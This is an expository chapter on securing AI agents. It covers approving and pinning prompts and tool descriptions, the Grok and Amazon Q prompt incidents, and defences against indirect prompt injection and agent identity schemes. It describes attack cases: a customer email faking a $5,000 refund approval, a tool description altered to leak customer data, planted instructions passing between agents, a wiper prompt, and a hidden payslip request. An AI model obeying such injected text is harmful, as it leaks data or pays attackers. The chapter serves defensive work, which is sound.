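Only some of the text can be reviewed and fixed in advance. The shop writes its refund assistant's system prompt before any customer gets in touch, so a second employee can review it and the harness can check that it hasn't changed since. But the assistant also reads customers' emails, which haven't been written at the time of that review. The prompt and the emails go into the same context, and either can change what the assistant does.

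| Text | Who writes it | Can the shop approve it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | Yes |
| Tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and what input it needs | The shop or the tool's supplier | Yes, but a supplier may change them later |
| Skills, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs | The shop or an outside author | Yes, if the harness loads only the approved copy |
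| Customers' messages | Customers | No |
| Web pages and tool results | Often strangers | No |
| Memory, the notes saved from earlier work | The assistant, based on whatever it had read | No, though an employee could review a note before the assistant reuses it |

### Treating a prompt as configuration

By default, BAB requires engineers to submit a job's settings for review, just like its code. A system prompt fits this rule easily. The shop could keep the prompt in its code repository, require a second employee to approve every change, and include the approved prompt's digest in the assistant's configuration. The harness would then compute the digest of the prompt it was about to use and stop if it didn't match the approved digest.

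The harness needs to make this comparison every time it loads the prompt. If it reads the prompt from a database for each request, an employee could edit the database while the assistant is running, and a check made only at start-up would miss the change.

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show why a company might want such a rule. Its chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

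If nobody else approved the change, BAB's configuration rule would have blocked it. But eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed it. If a reviewer approved the new prompt without noticing the line, the prompt would have counted as submitted and BAB would have accepted it.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the company admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", but it did not explain how.

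xAI therefore had a review process by then, but at least one person could change the live prompt without going through it. The configuration rule would have blocked this change too, as long as xAI enforced it at a point that every change had to pass through, as Google does with Borg Prime. The employee could still have used an emergency override, but a system like BAB would have notified the security team. At xAI, users on X noticed the strange answers first.

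### A published prompt may not be the one in use

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so the public could review every change. This lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but only if Grok is using the published prompt.

At about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that ran before the Grok bot. The update added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

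Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that a line xAI later blamed never appeared in the history of its public prompt repository. Anyone who looked there for the cause would have been misled. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

The published prompt contained other lines that looked suspicious. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another new instruction was to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. A reader could reasonably have blamed either line. After investigating, xAI instead blamed lines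 that the public had not seen, and outsiders could not repeat its tests.

BAB's default rules might not have blocked the July update, because the program's code added the old instructions. That code would have met the rules if a colleague had reviewed it, and xAI has not said whether anyone did. A check on the finished prompt would have been more reliable. The files in xAI's repository are mostly templates, with gaps that a program fills with details such as the date. Before each release, xAI could have its software fill the gaps with standard test values, compute the digest of the result and compare it with an approved digest. This check would have detected the July update because the old instructions would have changed the digest.

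A company could use remote attestation to convince outsiders that its harness accepts only the published prompt, as it could with model weights. Asking the chatbot for its prompt is much less reliable. Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, refused to reveal its prompt, then added that a display fault might have hidden the text. When another user did get a prompt out of it, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web.

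### A harmful prompt in an official release

A prompt can also reach users inside a software update. In July 2025, an intruder added a prompt to an extension that runs Amazon Q, AWS's AI coding assistant, in the code editor Visual Studio Code. The prompt contained instructions for the agent to return the user's computer to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the attack.

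AWS released the prompt in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. By then, people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The injected code ran when the extension started and tried to pass the prompt to the agent, but the call failed because of a syntax error.

The intruder got in through AWS's build system. AWS (2025) explains that the system automatically built changes proposed by outsiders, and that these changes could run code that read an access token from the build machine's memory. That token could write to the extension's repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used the token to add the malicious code, which AWS's process "automatically included in a release".

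Provenance alone would not have blocked this release, because AWS's build system did build the extension from the official repository. AWS needed to require a second person's approval for every change to the repository, including changes made with the build system's token. It could also have kept the token away from code written by strangers, as Spradlin and colleagues recommend for signing keys.

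The digest was still useful afterwards. AWS published the digest of version 1.84.0 with its warning, so a company could search its computers for that exact file and remove it.

### Tools and skills that change after approval

An agent's model gets most of its information about its tools from their descriptions, which the harness includes in the model's input. Suppose the shop gives its refund assistant a parcel-tracking tool that a delivery company runs on its own servers. The shop approves the tool, which is described as taking a parcel number and returning the parcel's location. A month later, someone at the delivery company adds a sentence to the description instructing agents to send the customer's home address and order history with every request. The shop's code, system prompt and model weights are unchanged, but the assistant may start giving away customers' data.

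This can happen because many agents fetch tool descriptions over the network. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, the tool's server supplies the descriptions and can replace them at any time. Proposals to make this safer borrow two methods from ordinary software:

- **Pinning.** The shop records the digest of the description that it approved. If the server later sends a different one, the harness disables the tool until an employee has reviewed the change.
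- **Signing.** The delivery company signs each version of the description, and the harness accepts any version with a valid signature. The shop has less reviewing to do, but it gets no protection if the delivery company itself adds the harmful sentence.

This is similar to choosing whether an access rule should specify a program's digest or trust a name. A shop could use both approaches, automatically accepting signed corrections to low-risk tools and pinning the description of any tool that handles money or personal data.

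The same methods work for skills. A skill for handling damaged goods might contain a page of instructions, a form letter and a script that calculates the refund. The author could sign all the files together, as developers do with model weights, so that nobody could combine the approved instructions with a different script.

Neither method covers anything outside the approved files. The delivery company could leave its tool's description unchanged and make the program behind it return false locations. A skill could tell the agent to fetch its latest instructions from a website, and whoever controlled the website could then change the agent's behaviour without altering any file in the skill. A reviewer should treat such a line as permission for an outsider to edit the prompt.

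Agents can also pick up instructions from files that look like settings. A programmer who downloads someone else's software project gets any configuration files it contains. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's extensions. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. The files were on the user's disk before the agent started, but nobody at the user's company had approved them.

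### What can a reviewer predict from a changed line?

In February, a reviewer who read Grok's new instruction about Musk and Trump could have roughly predicted its effect. The instructions behind the July incident were harder to judge.

xAI ran experiments in which it tested parts of the prompt separately, and it blamed three lines. One encouraged Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending people who are politically correct. The second began "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", and asked Grok to reflect these in its reply. The third asked Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that the lines caused Grok to match the tone of hateful posts in the same thread and to put being engaging ahead of its other values.

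A reviewer might well have questioned the first line. The other two look like ordinary advice on style, and many companies probably have similar lines in their chatbots' prompts. Their effect depended on what people on X were writing, which a reviewer could not have learned from the prompt. The incident is good evidence that a few harmless-looking words can have serious effects, but it comes from one company's account of its own failure, and xAI gave no figures for how much each line contributed.

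A model can also behave in ways that no line in its prompt asks for. *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in July 2025 users found the newly released Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although its prompt did not tell it to. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this while it worked on a fix to the model. A prompt that is safe with one model may therefore need another line with the next.

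A reviewer therefore needs test results as well as the changed text. Suppose the shop wants to add "Be generous with loyal customers" to its refund assistant's prompt. The reviewer could run the same 1,000 test emails with the old prompt and the new one. If wrong refunds rose from 10 to 60, she would have good reason to reject the change. If they rose from 10 to 12, she couldn't tell whether the new line had made a difference, because a gap that small often appears by chance when a model picks its words partly at random. She would need many more tests to detect a small effect.

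She should also inspect the characters in the file, not just the words on her screen. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) reports that invisible characters could hide commands from the user. A digest would show that someone had changed the file, but a reviewer who saw two texts that looked identical might approve the new one anyway.

### Text that arrives after the check

Ordinary software treats a customer's email as data, so a program that files emails by date will file one containing the words "refund everyone" like any other. But a language model receives the system prompt, the email and the tool results as one sequence of text, and can follow an instruction found anywhere in it.

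**Prompt injection** attacks exploit this. In a direct attack, the person talking to the model writes the malicious instruction. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides it in something the agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, document or email. For example, a customer could end a complaint about a broken lamp with a note claiming that the shop's manager had approved a $5,000 refund, and the refund assistant might treat the note as an instruction from the shop.

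The shop can't review an email that the customer hasn't written yet, and the assistant can't ignore the email, because it needs to learn from it that the lamp is broken. The email should therefore affect the assistant's decision in some ways and not in others. In the CrowdStrike and Google Cloud outages, new data also changed what reviewed programs did, but those companies wrote the data themselves and could have tested it first. The shop's data comes from strangers, some of whom may be trying to cheat it.

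Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, filter the incoming text, or label it with its source. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that these defences generally depend on the model's learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee. An attacker can keep rewording the note until one version works. Other defences use ordinary software to restrict what the agent can do, whatever the email contains.

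### Writing the plan before reading the email

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such defence, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the agent's security rules before making it.

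Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to refund the order mentioned in a customer's email if it meets the shop's conditions. The privileged model could write a program like this without reading the email:

```
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
order = find_order(number)
if order.days_since_delivery <= 30 and order.price <= 50:
    refund_to_original_card(order)
```

A note demanding 5,000 dollars has no effect on this program. The note might mislead the quarantined model, but the model can only return a value for `number`. Text from the email can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property **control-flow integrity**.

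The customer could still trick the quarantined model into returning the number of someone else's order. Every step of the plan would run as intended, but the assistant would refund the wrong order. CaMeL therefore also checks the values that each tool receives. The shop could add a rule that allows a refund only if the order belongs to the person who sent the email.

The program that enforces these rules is ordinary code, so a company can review it, build it and check it with a system like BAB. The company still has to trust the privileged model to write a sensible plan, but the attacker's text never reaches that model.

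### Labelling where text came from

CaMeL works best when someone can plan the whole task in advance. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent make some decisions as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it attaches two labels to each piece of data:

- **Integrity** shows whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything made from both kinds is untrusted, so combining T and U gives U.
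- **Confidentiality** lists who may read the data. Anything made from two sources is open only to people who may read both. If support and accounts may read an order record, and support and legal may read a complaint, only support may read a summary of the two.

The labels also apply to the agent's context. Once the model reads an untrusted email, the context becomes untrusted, and so does every action the model chooses afterwards. FIDES checks two main rules before a tool runs. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. A message may contain only information that all its recipients are allowed to read.

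If the agent read every email in full, it would lose the ability to make payments almost immediately. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a variable, such as `#read_emails_0`. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. It can also have a separate, quarantined model answer a question about the text and limit the form of the answer.

For example, the refund assistant could ask whether the customer reports a damaged item and accept only "yes" or "no". A dishonest customer can still get a false "yes", as he could by lying to a human employee, but he can't fit an instruction to pay 5,000 dollars into a one-word answer. The shop's rules could allow a small refund based on such an answer while blocking one based on the email's full text.

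Someone has to decide which labels are right. Costa and colleagues treat user messages as trusted by default, which makes sense for an employee's personal assistant. The refund assistant's users are customers, so the shop would have to label their messages untrusted. FIDES also assumes that the system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the delivery company slipped a harmful sentence into a tool description, FIDES would trust it as much as the shop's own instructions. The guarantee therefore depends on the shop reviewing and pinning those texts first.

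### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 realistic tasks in four simulated settings, with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks. Twenty succeeded against a defence in which the model first discards the tools it doesn't need. When FIDES enforced its rules, no attack that violated those rules succeeded.

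An attacker can't get past these checks with more persuasive wording, because the checks depend on the labels and not on the text. But the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company like the shop couldn't do this, because it can't know where future attackers will hide their instructions.

The rules also stopped agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack:

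| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across all the tasks, FIDES's completion rate was about 30 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. Some of these failures were unavoidable under the rules. In several banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The file might be a genuine bill or an attacker's forgery, and FIDES blocked the payment in either case. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the variables or read untrusted text it didn't need.

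Better models make fewer mistakes of this second kind. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old. In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL agents with five models. Their extension of CaMeL to groups of agents lost fewer tasks with more capable models, and the loss was modest for the strongest ones.

The rules can't guarantee that the agent makes good decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large payment, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. FIDES allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data. An attacker might also get the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary, and the agent could send it if the rule checks only the recipient.

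### Asking a person during the work

A blocked action doesn't have to end the task, because the harness can ask a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES. Researchers compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected agent that could take any action without asking. Many companies would not let an unprotected agent do this. In Visual Studio Code, for example, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot can read files by itself but asks the user before using most other tools.

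Kolluri and colleagues instead counted how many approvals an agent needed to complete its tasks. On AgentDojo, even basic labelling reduced this number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, because the harness could allow actions that clearly met the rules. They then built Prudentia, an agent that uses FIDES and also tells the model about the labels and rules so it can plan around them. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

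Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a text instead of an action. Suppose an email lists ten jobs. If the agent reads the list as untrusted text, the user may have to approve each action separately. If she first reads the email and marks it as trusted, the agent can do all ten jobs after that single approval.

This brings back a form of review, but it happens during the work and covers a single email. As in any review, the reviewer may miss something, and here one careless approval covers ten actions. The experiments don't show how often people would make this mistake, because Kolluri and colleagues used harmless tasks and assumed the user would approve every request.

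### When one agent passes text to another

Many companies divide work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not necessarily protect the group. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The coordinator gets the applications from a database agent, summarises them, and passes the summary to a third agent that sends messages. An attacker has planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

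The first two agents keep the database text away from their privileged models, so the planted instruction doesn't change their plans. But the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that sends the details to the attacker. Each agent followed its own rules, but the text lost its untrusted label as it passed between them.

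The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Even a 0.2% success rate matters because an attacker who knows how a company's agents communicate can target the weak point, as the example shows.

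### Permissions that shrink during the work

A Google service keeps the same identity for as long as it runs, and other services usually give that identity the same access all day. Peters-Gill's and Costa's experiments suggest that this would give an agent too much access. The refund assistant may be safe to trust with payments when it starts a task but not a few seconds later, after it has read a stranger's email, even though its code, weights and system prompt have not changed.

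The shop could therefore reduce the assistant's permissions according to what it has read:

| What is in the assistant's context | What it may do without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| The system prompt and trusted fields from the order record | Issue refunds within the shop's limits and correct a delivery date |
| A "yes" or "no" answer about the customer's email | Refund up to 50 dollars to the card that paid for the order |
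| The full text of the email | Look up this customer's order and reply to this customer |
| The full text of the email and another customer's record | Draft a reply for an employee to check |

The price in the order record comes from the shop, but the customer may have typed the delivery instructions, so the shop should label that field untrusted.

The harness has to enforce these limits, because the model may already be following the attacker's instructions. For the same reason, the harness can't restore permissions by asking the model whether the email was safe. It can restore full permissions by clearing the context and starting a new task. But if the assistant saves a note about the email and reads it next week, the note has to keep its untrusted label. Otherwise, an attacker could get an instruction saved in the assistant's memory and wait for the payment permissions to return.

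## What could a service check before granting an agent's request?

When an AI agent asks a company's payroll service for an employee's record, the service can check the agent's credentials, much as the address-book service checks Gmail's certificate. But those credentials usually reveal little about what determines the agent's behaviour. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources, including standards, laws, research papers and industry reports, and concludes that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a certificate or token, and not its content, such as the model weights and the system prompt.

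An agent with a valid certificate may therefore exceed its instructions just after the payroll service accepts the agent. Some researchers want to put more information into the credential, while others would have ordinary software check each request, regardless of what kind of agent sent it.

### What an agent's identity shows today

"The agent's identity" can mean at least four things, according to Otsuka and colleagues. For a payroll assistant, they would be:

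- **The model:** the weights that produce its decisions.
- **The agent:** the system prompt, tools and settings that turn the model into a payroll assistant.
- **The workload:** one running copy of the harness on one machine.
- **The delegated authority:** the permission that a payroll clerk has given it to act for her.

The most mature technology identifies the workload. SPIFFE is a public standard for giving identities to programs, and its reference software, SPIRE, issues them in three steps:

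1. The company registers an identity, such as `payroll-assistant`, with the conditions that a program must meet to receive it.
2. When a program requests the identity, SPIRE's software on the same machine inspects the program. It can check the user account the program runs under, the digest of its container image and the cloud machine it is on.
3. If the program meets the conditions, SPIRE gives it a short-lived certificate, which it can use for mutual TLS connections.

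If the company's conditions for issuing a certificate include the digest of a reviewed harness, the certificate is evidence of reviewed code, as an ALTS certificate is at Google. If the conditions include only a user account, anyone who can start a program under that account can get the certificate. Neither check covers a system prompt that the harness loads later from a database, or a model that it calls over the internet.

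Google, Microsoft and Amazon now offer their cloud customers identities for agents. The assurance such an identity gives depends on what the provider checks before issuing it. Inside Google, a service's certificate is evidence of reviewed code only because BAB checks the program before the certificate is issued. A cloud customer who wants the same assurance from an agent's identity needs a similar check on the harness, and further checks on the model and the prompt.

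Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A payroll service that receives a shared key can't identify which agent is calling, let alone which model the agent runs on.

A certificate also identifies only the program at the other end of the connection. If the payroll assistant sends its request through a separate tool server, the payroll service receives the tool server's certificate. AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would have the assistant sign each request as well, so that its identity reaches the payroll service. The signature covers the address, the time and a number the assistant never reuses, so a thief who copies one signed request can't use it to make another. In April 2026, the draft's section on security considerations was still a placeholder.

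The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also begun work on agent identity. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on authenticating agents, authorizing them, recording their actions so they can't later deny them, controlling prompt injection, and governance. A separate initiative on agent standards started the same month. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the concept paper sets a direction but gives no guidance on implementation, so a payroll company could not build a check from it.

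### Adding the model and the task to the credential

Remote attestation already has a standard report format, the Entity Attestation Token, but it has no fields for AI. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose some. Their token can include:

- the model's name and the digest of its weights
- the digest of an input policy, which limits the conditions under which the agent may operate, such as its location
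- the interfaces that the agent may call
- the agent's owner and how long it keeps data
- an identifier for the training data

Different parties can sign different parts of the token. The hardware attests to the isolated environment, which measures the agent's software and model files. Because the digest comes from the layer beneath the agent, a dishonest agent can't simply report the digest of an approved model. The agent's operator can sign the agent's section, and each model's developer can sign the section for that model. The payroll service sends a fresh random value with its request for a token, and the token must contain that value. This stops the agent from reusing an old token.

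Some fields in the token prove more than others. A machine can compute the digest of a weights file while loading it, but it can't work out from the weights which data the developer used, so the training data field depends on the honesty of whoever signed it. The input policy is separate from the system prompt, which Messous and colleagues leave for future versions, along with tools. When an agent uses a rented model, the token contains a model name, which the payroll service compares with a statement from the provider.

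The draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. The February 2026 version was due to expire on 27 August 2026 unless renewed. An earlier individual draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), was meant to attest what an agent can do, including its reasoning, but it expired without a second version. Capabilities are harder to attest than files because no chip can measure how well a model reasons.

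Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, would instead tie the credential to the task. Suppose Nadia, a payroll clerk, tells the assistant to find out why Omar's October pay was too low. An issuing service computes the digest of her instruction and signs a credential containing it, along with the assistant's permissions, perhaps `payroll:read` and `email:draft`. If the assistant passes part of the job to a second agent, the issuer creates a new credential for it under these rules:

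- It contains the same digest of Nadia's instruction.
- Its permissions are the same as the first agent's or narrower, so the second agent might get only `payroll:read`.
- It expires no later than the first credential.
- It lists every credential before it in the chain, up to a maximum of ten handovers.

By default, a credential lasts an hour. If Nadia's company withdraws the first credential, every credential that descends from it stops working too.

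The payroll service can check that the request began with Nadia's instruction if someone gives it the text to compare with the digest. But the digest can't show that the agent is still following that instruction, because the agent keeps the same credential even if a malicious email misleads it. Information about the agent's program is optional, and Yakung includes no field for the weights or the system prompt. The draft dates from March 2026, and IETF drafts last at most six months unless renewed.

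### Proofs about the program and the request

A service that accepts a credential has to trust its signers. Two research groups have tried to replace some of that trust with zero-knowledge proofs, similar to those proposed for model training.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, build an agent's identifier from the digest of its program, the digest of its settings, its user's identifier and a readable name, and record it on a blockchain. The agent then produces three kinds of proof:

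1. A camera image of the user matches the face template stored in the agent's settings.
2. The digest of the settings matches the one on the blockchain.
3. At each step of the task, the registered program correctly processed what it received, and the previous step's proof was valid.

Someone who steals the agent's key therefore can't use it to run a different program. The last proof also covers the whole sequence of steps, so nobody can remove or reorder steps unnoticed.

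The proofs take a long time to make. In tests on an Apple M1 computer, the face check took 15 seconds to prove, the settings about 31 seconds and each step of the task 38 to 40 seconds. A task with ten steps would need more than six minutes for proofs alone. Checking the third step and everything before it took only 93 milliseconds.

The language model runs on the provider's server. Lin and colleagues prove that a reply came from that server and that the agent's program handled it correctly. These proofs would still be valid if the provider replaced the model.

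Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, concentrate on the request. They argue that knowing who an agent is, and even who gave it authority, doesn't establish that one particular request is allowed. Their proof would have to satisfy four conditions together:

BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

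If the company used an outside payroll provider, these conditions would mean that:

- **BindPrincipal:** the agent knows the secret behind its public identifier.
- **BindRequest:** the proof is for this request, such as reading Omar's October payslip, and no other.
- **BindContext:** the proof is for the present circumstances, such as the current risk level.
- **SatisfyPolicy:** the agent's private attributes, the request and the circumstances satisfy the access rule.

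The payroll provider could confirm that the assistant had enough clearance without learning what its clearance was. It would also check that the proof was recent and that nobody had used it before:

Accept = valid proof ∧ unused number ∧ current time within the allowed period

The prototype of this design ties the agent's secret to the digest of a plan and checks the plan against a rule, but it leaves out the circumstances. Making a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it took about 309, including the time to start the software.

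Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that an agent may carry out a different request from the one that was approved. A gateway could approve a plan to read Omar's payslip, and the agent could then do something else. The payroll service can avoid part of this problem by checking the proof itself and executing only the request that the proof covers. It still can't control what the agent does with the payslip afterwards.

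### Checking each request outside the agent

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) treats the whole agent as untrusted, without trying to establish which model or prompt it is using. It puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs on a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change the rules.

When Nadia sends the assistant a message, her software uses a secret key to compute a code over her name, the session, the message's digest, the time and a number it uses only once. The gateway checks the code and records Nadia as the active user. Every tool call must refer to her latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether her role allows the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable and whether the agent has made too many calls. An email that claims to come from the head of payroll doesn't affect these checks, because its author doesn't have the head of payroll's key.

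Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents. In most of the attacks, someone without authority asked for a dangerous action. He ran each attack five times on each model and counted a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action even once. Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. The other models that completed the test refused between 38% and 75% of them, and Opus 4.8, the most expensive, refused half.

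With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls succeeded. As Kodathala acknowledges, this was to be expected, because the rules denied those tools to everyone but the owner. But the result does show that a company can get the same protection from the gateway whichever model it uses.

His comparison of different kinds of rule is more informative. Of the 11 incidents in *Agents of Chaos*, he judged nine to be within the gateway's scope:

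| Rules | Incidents blocked |
|---|---|
| User's identity and the call's arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five incidents that the argument rules missed, an attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner needed. Because the rules did not depend on who was asking, they could only allow the tool for both or block it for both.

Kodathala wrote the study alone, and he also designed the gateway, wrote its rules and chose the tests. He compared the gateway with his own reduced versions of two rival designs instead of running the originals. One of these designs, the delegation tokens, is meant to work alongside other rules. One of the 15 models completed only four of the eight attacks.

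He also reports results that are less favourable to his system. On a set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it used a list of known payees to do this, and the user's identity made no difference. The list also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. In another test, the agent still had its built-in tools and used them without contacting the gateway. A payroll service can prevent this by accepting requests only through the gateway.

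The proposals cover different parts of the problem:

| Proposal | What it ties together | Who or what vouches for it | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | A running program and the conditions for its identity | The company's SPIRE system | The weights, the prompt and the agent's next action |
| Attestation token for AI agents | The weights, input policy, permitted interfaces and owner | Hardware where available, the operator and the model's developer | The prompt, the tools and the weights of a rented model |
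| ACAP | The user's instruction, the permissions and the chain of agents | The service that issues the credentials | The model, the prompt and whether the agent follows the instruction |
| Binding Agent ID | The program, its settings, the user and each step | Zero-knowledge proofs and a blockchain record | The weights of a rented model and whether its decisions are sensible |
| Zero-knowledge prototype | The agent's secret, a plan and a rule | A proof that the gateway checks | The circumstances and whether the agent follows the plan |
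| aiAuthZ | The user's latest message and the details of each call | The gateway | The code, weights and prompt, and misuse within the user's own permissions |

### A request for Omar's payslip

A payroll service could combine several of these ideas. Before the company releases its payroll assistant, its release system could sign a manifest like this, with the digests shortened:

```
agent:          payroll-assistant
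harness image:  sha256:4be1...
model weights:  sha256:91c0...
system prompt:  sha256:d27a...
tool list:      sha256:0f5c...
evaluation:     "Payroll limits, version 2"
result:         no unauthorised reads in 1,000 runs
tested by:      outside testing company, with its signature
valid until:    16 October 2026
signed by:      company release system
```

If the company rents its model, the manifest can give only the provider's name for the model, ideally with a date or version number.

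A signed manifest doesn't identify the program that presents it. The engineer who wrote the copying program could attach the payroll assistant's manifest to her own software, and the signature would still be valid. To connect the manifest to the running agent, the assistant runs in a trusted execution environment, whose hardware report includes the digest of the harness and the public key that the harness uses for its connections.

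Nadia now asks the assistant why Omar's pay was too low, and the assistant requests his October payslip. The payroll service makes these checks in order:

1. **The connection.** The caller holds the private key for a valid `payroll-assistant` certificate.
2. **The harness.** A fresh hardware report contains that key and the harness digest from the manifest.
3. **The manifest.** The company's release system signed it, and it has not expired.
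4. **The model, prompt and tools.** The harness has compared the digest of each with the manifest. The payroll service relies on the harness for this, because reviewers approved the code that makes the comparison.
5. **The evaluation.** An accepted tester signed a result for this combination of model, prompt and tools.
6. **The user.** A short-lived ticket shows that the assistant is acting for Nadia, and Nadia may see Omar's payslip.
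7. **The request.** The assistant may read payslips, Nadia's current task concerns Omar, and the assistant has not exceeded its limit on requests.

The service can make the first five checks when the assistant connects, and repeat them every hour or whenever the harness loads a new prompt. It has to make the last two for every request, because an assistant that is allowed to read Omar's payslip for one task may have no reason to read any payslip for the next.

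The payroll service needs a source other than the model to confirm that the task concerns Omar. Nadia could select his name in a form before the assistant starts, and the ticket could include his employee number. This takes her a few seconds and gives the payroll service a limit it can enforce without interpreting her instruction.

### Four ways the request could go wrong

**Someone alters the prompt.** An employee with access to the prompt database adds a line telling the assistant to include bank details in every reply. The harness compares the prompt with the manifest and stops because they no longer match. If the employee also changes the harness to skip this check, the hardware report contains a different digest and the payroll service refuses the connection. The line would get through only if the employee persuaded a reviewer to approve it and the evaluation missed its effect.

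**Someone substitutes the model.** If the company runs its own weights, the same comparison detects the change. With a rented model, the harness receives only the model name the provider returns, so a smaller model under the same name would pass all seven checks. The company would need the provider to attest to the weights, or would need to run regular statistical tests on the answers.

**The assistant reads a malicious instruction.** Omar's complaint includes a forwarded email with a hidden instruction to fetch the directors' payslips as well. The harness, weights and prompt are unchanged, so the first five checks pass. Checking Nadia's permissions doesn't help either, because her job allows her to see the directors' pay. Kodathala notes the same weakness in aiAuthZ, where only the rules on arguments and the number of calls can limit an injected instruction that falls within the user's own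 authority. Here, the payroll service refuses to release the directors' payslips because the ticket names only Omar. If the hidden instruction had been to send Omar's payslip to a stranger, the service would have released the payslip, and the harness would have had to block the message.

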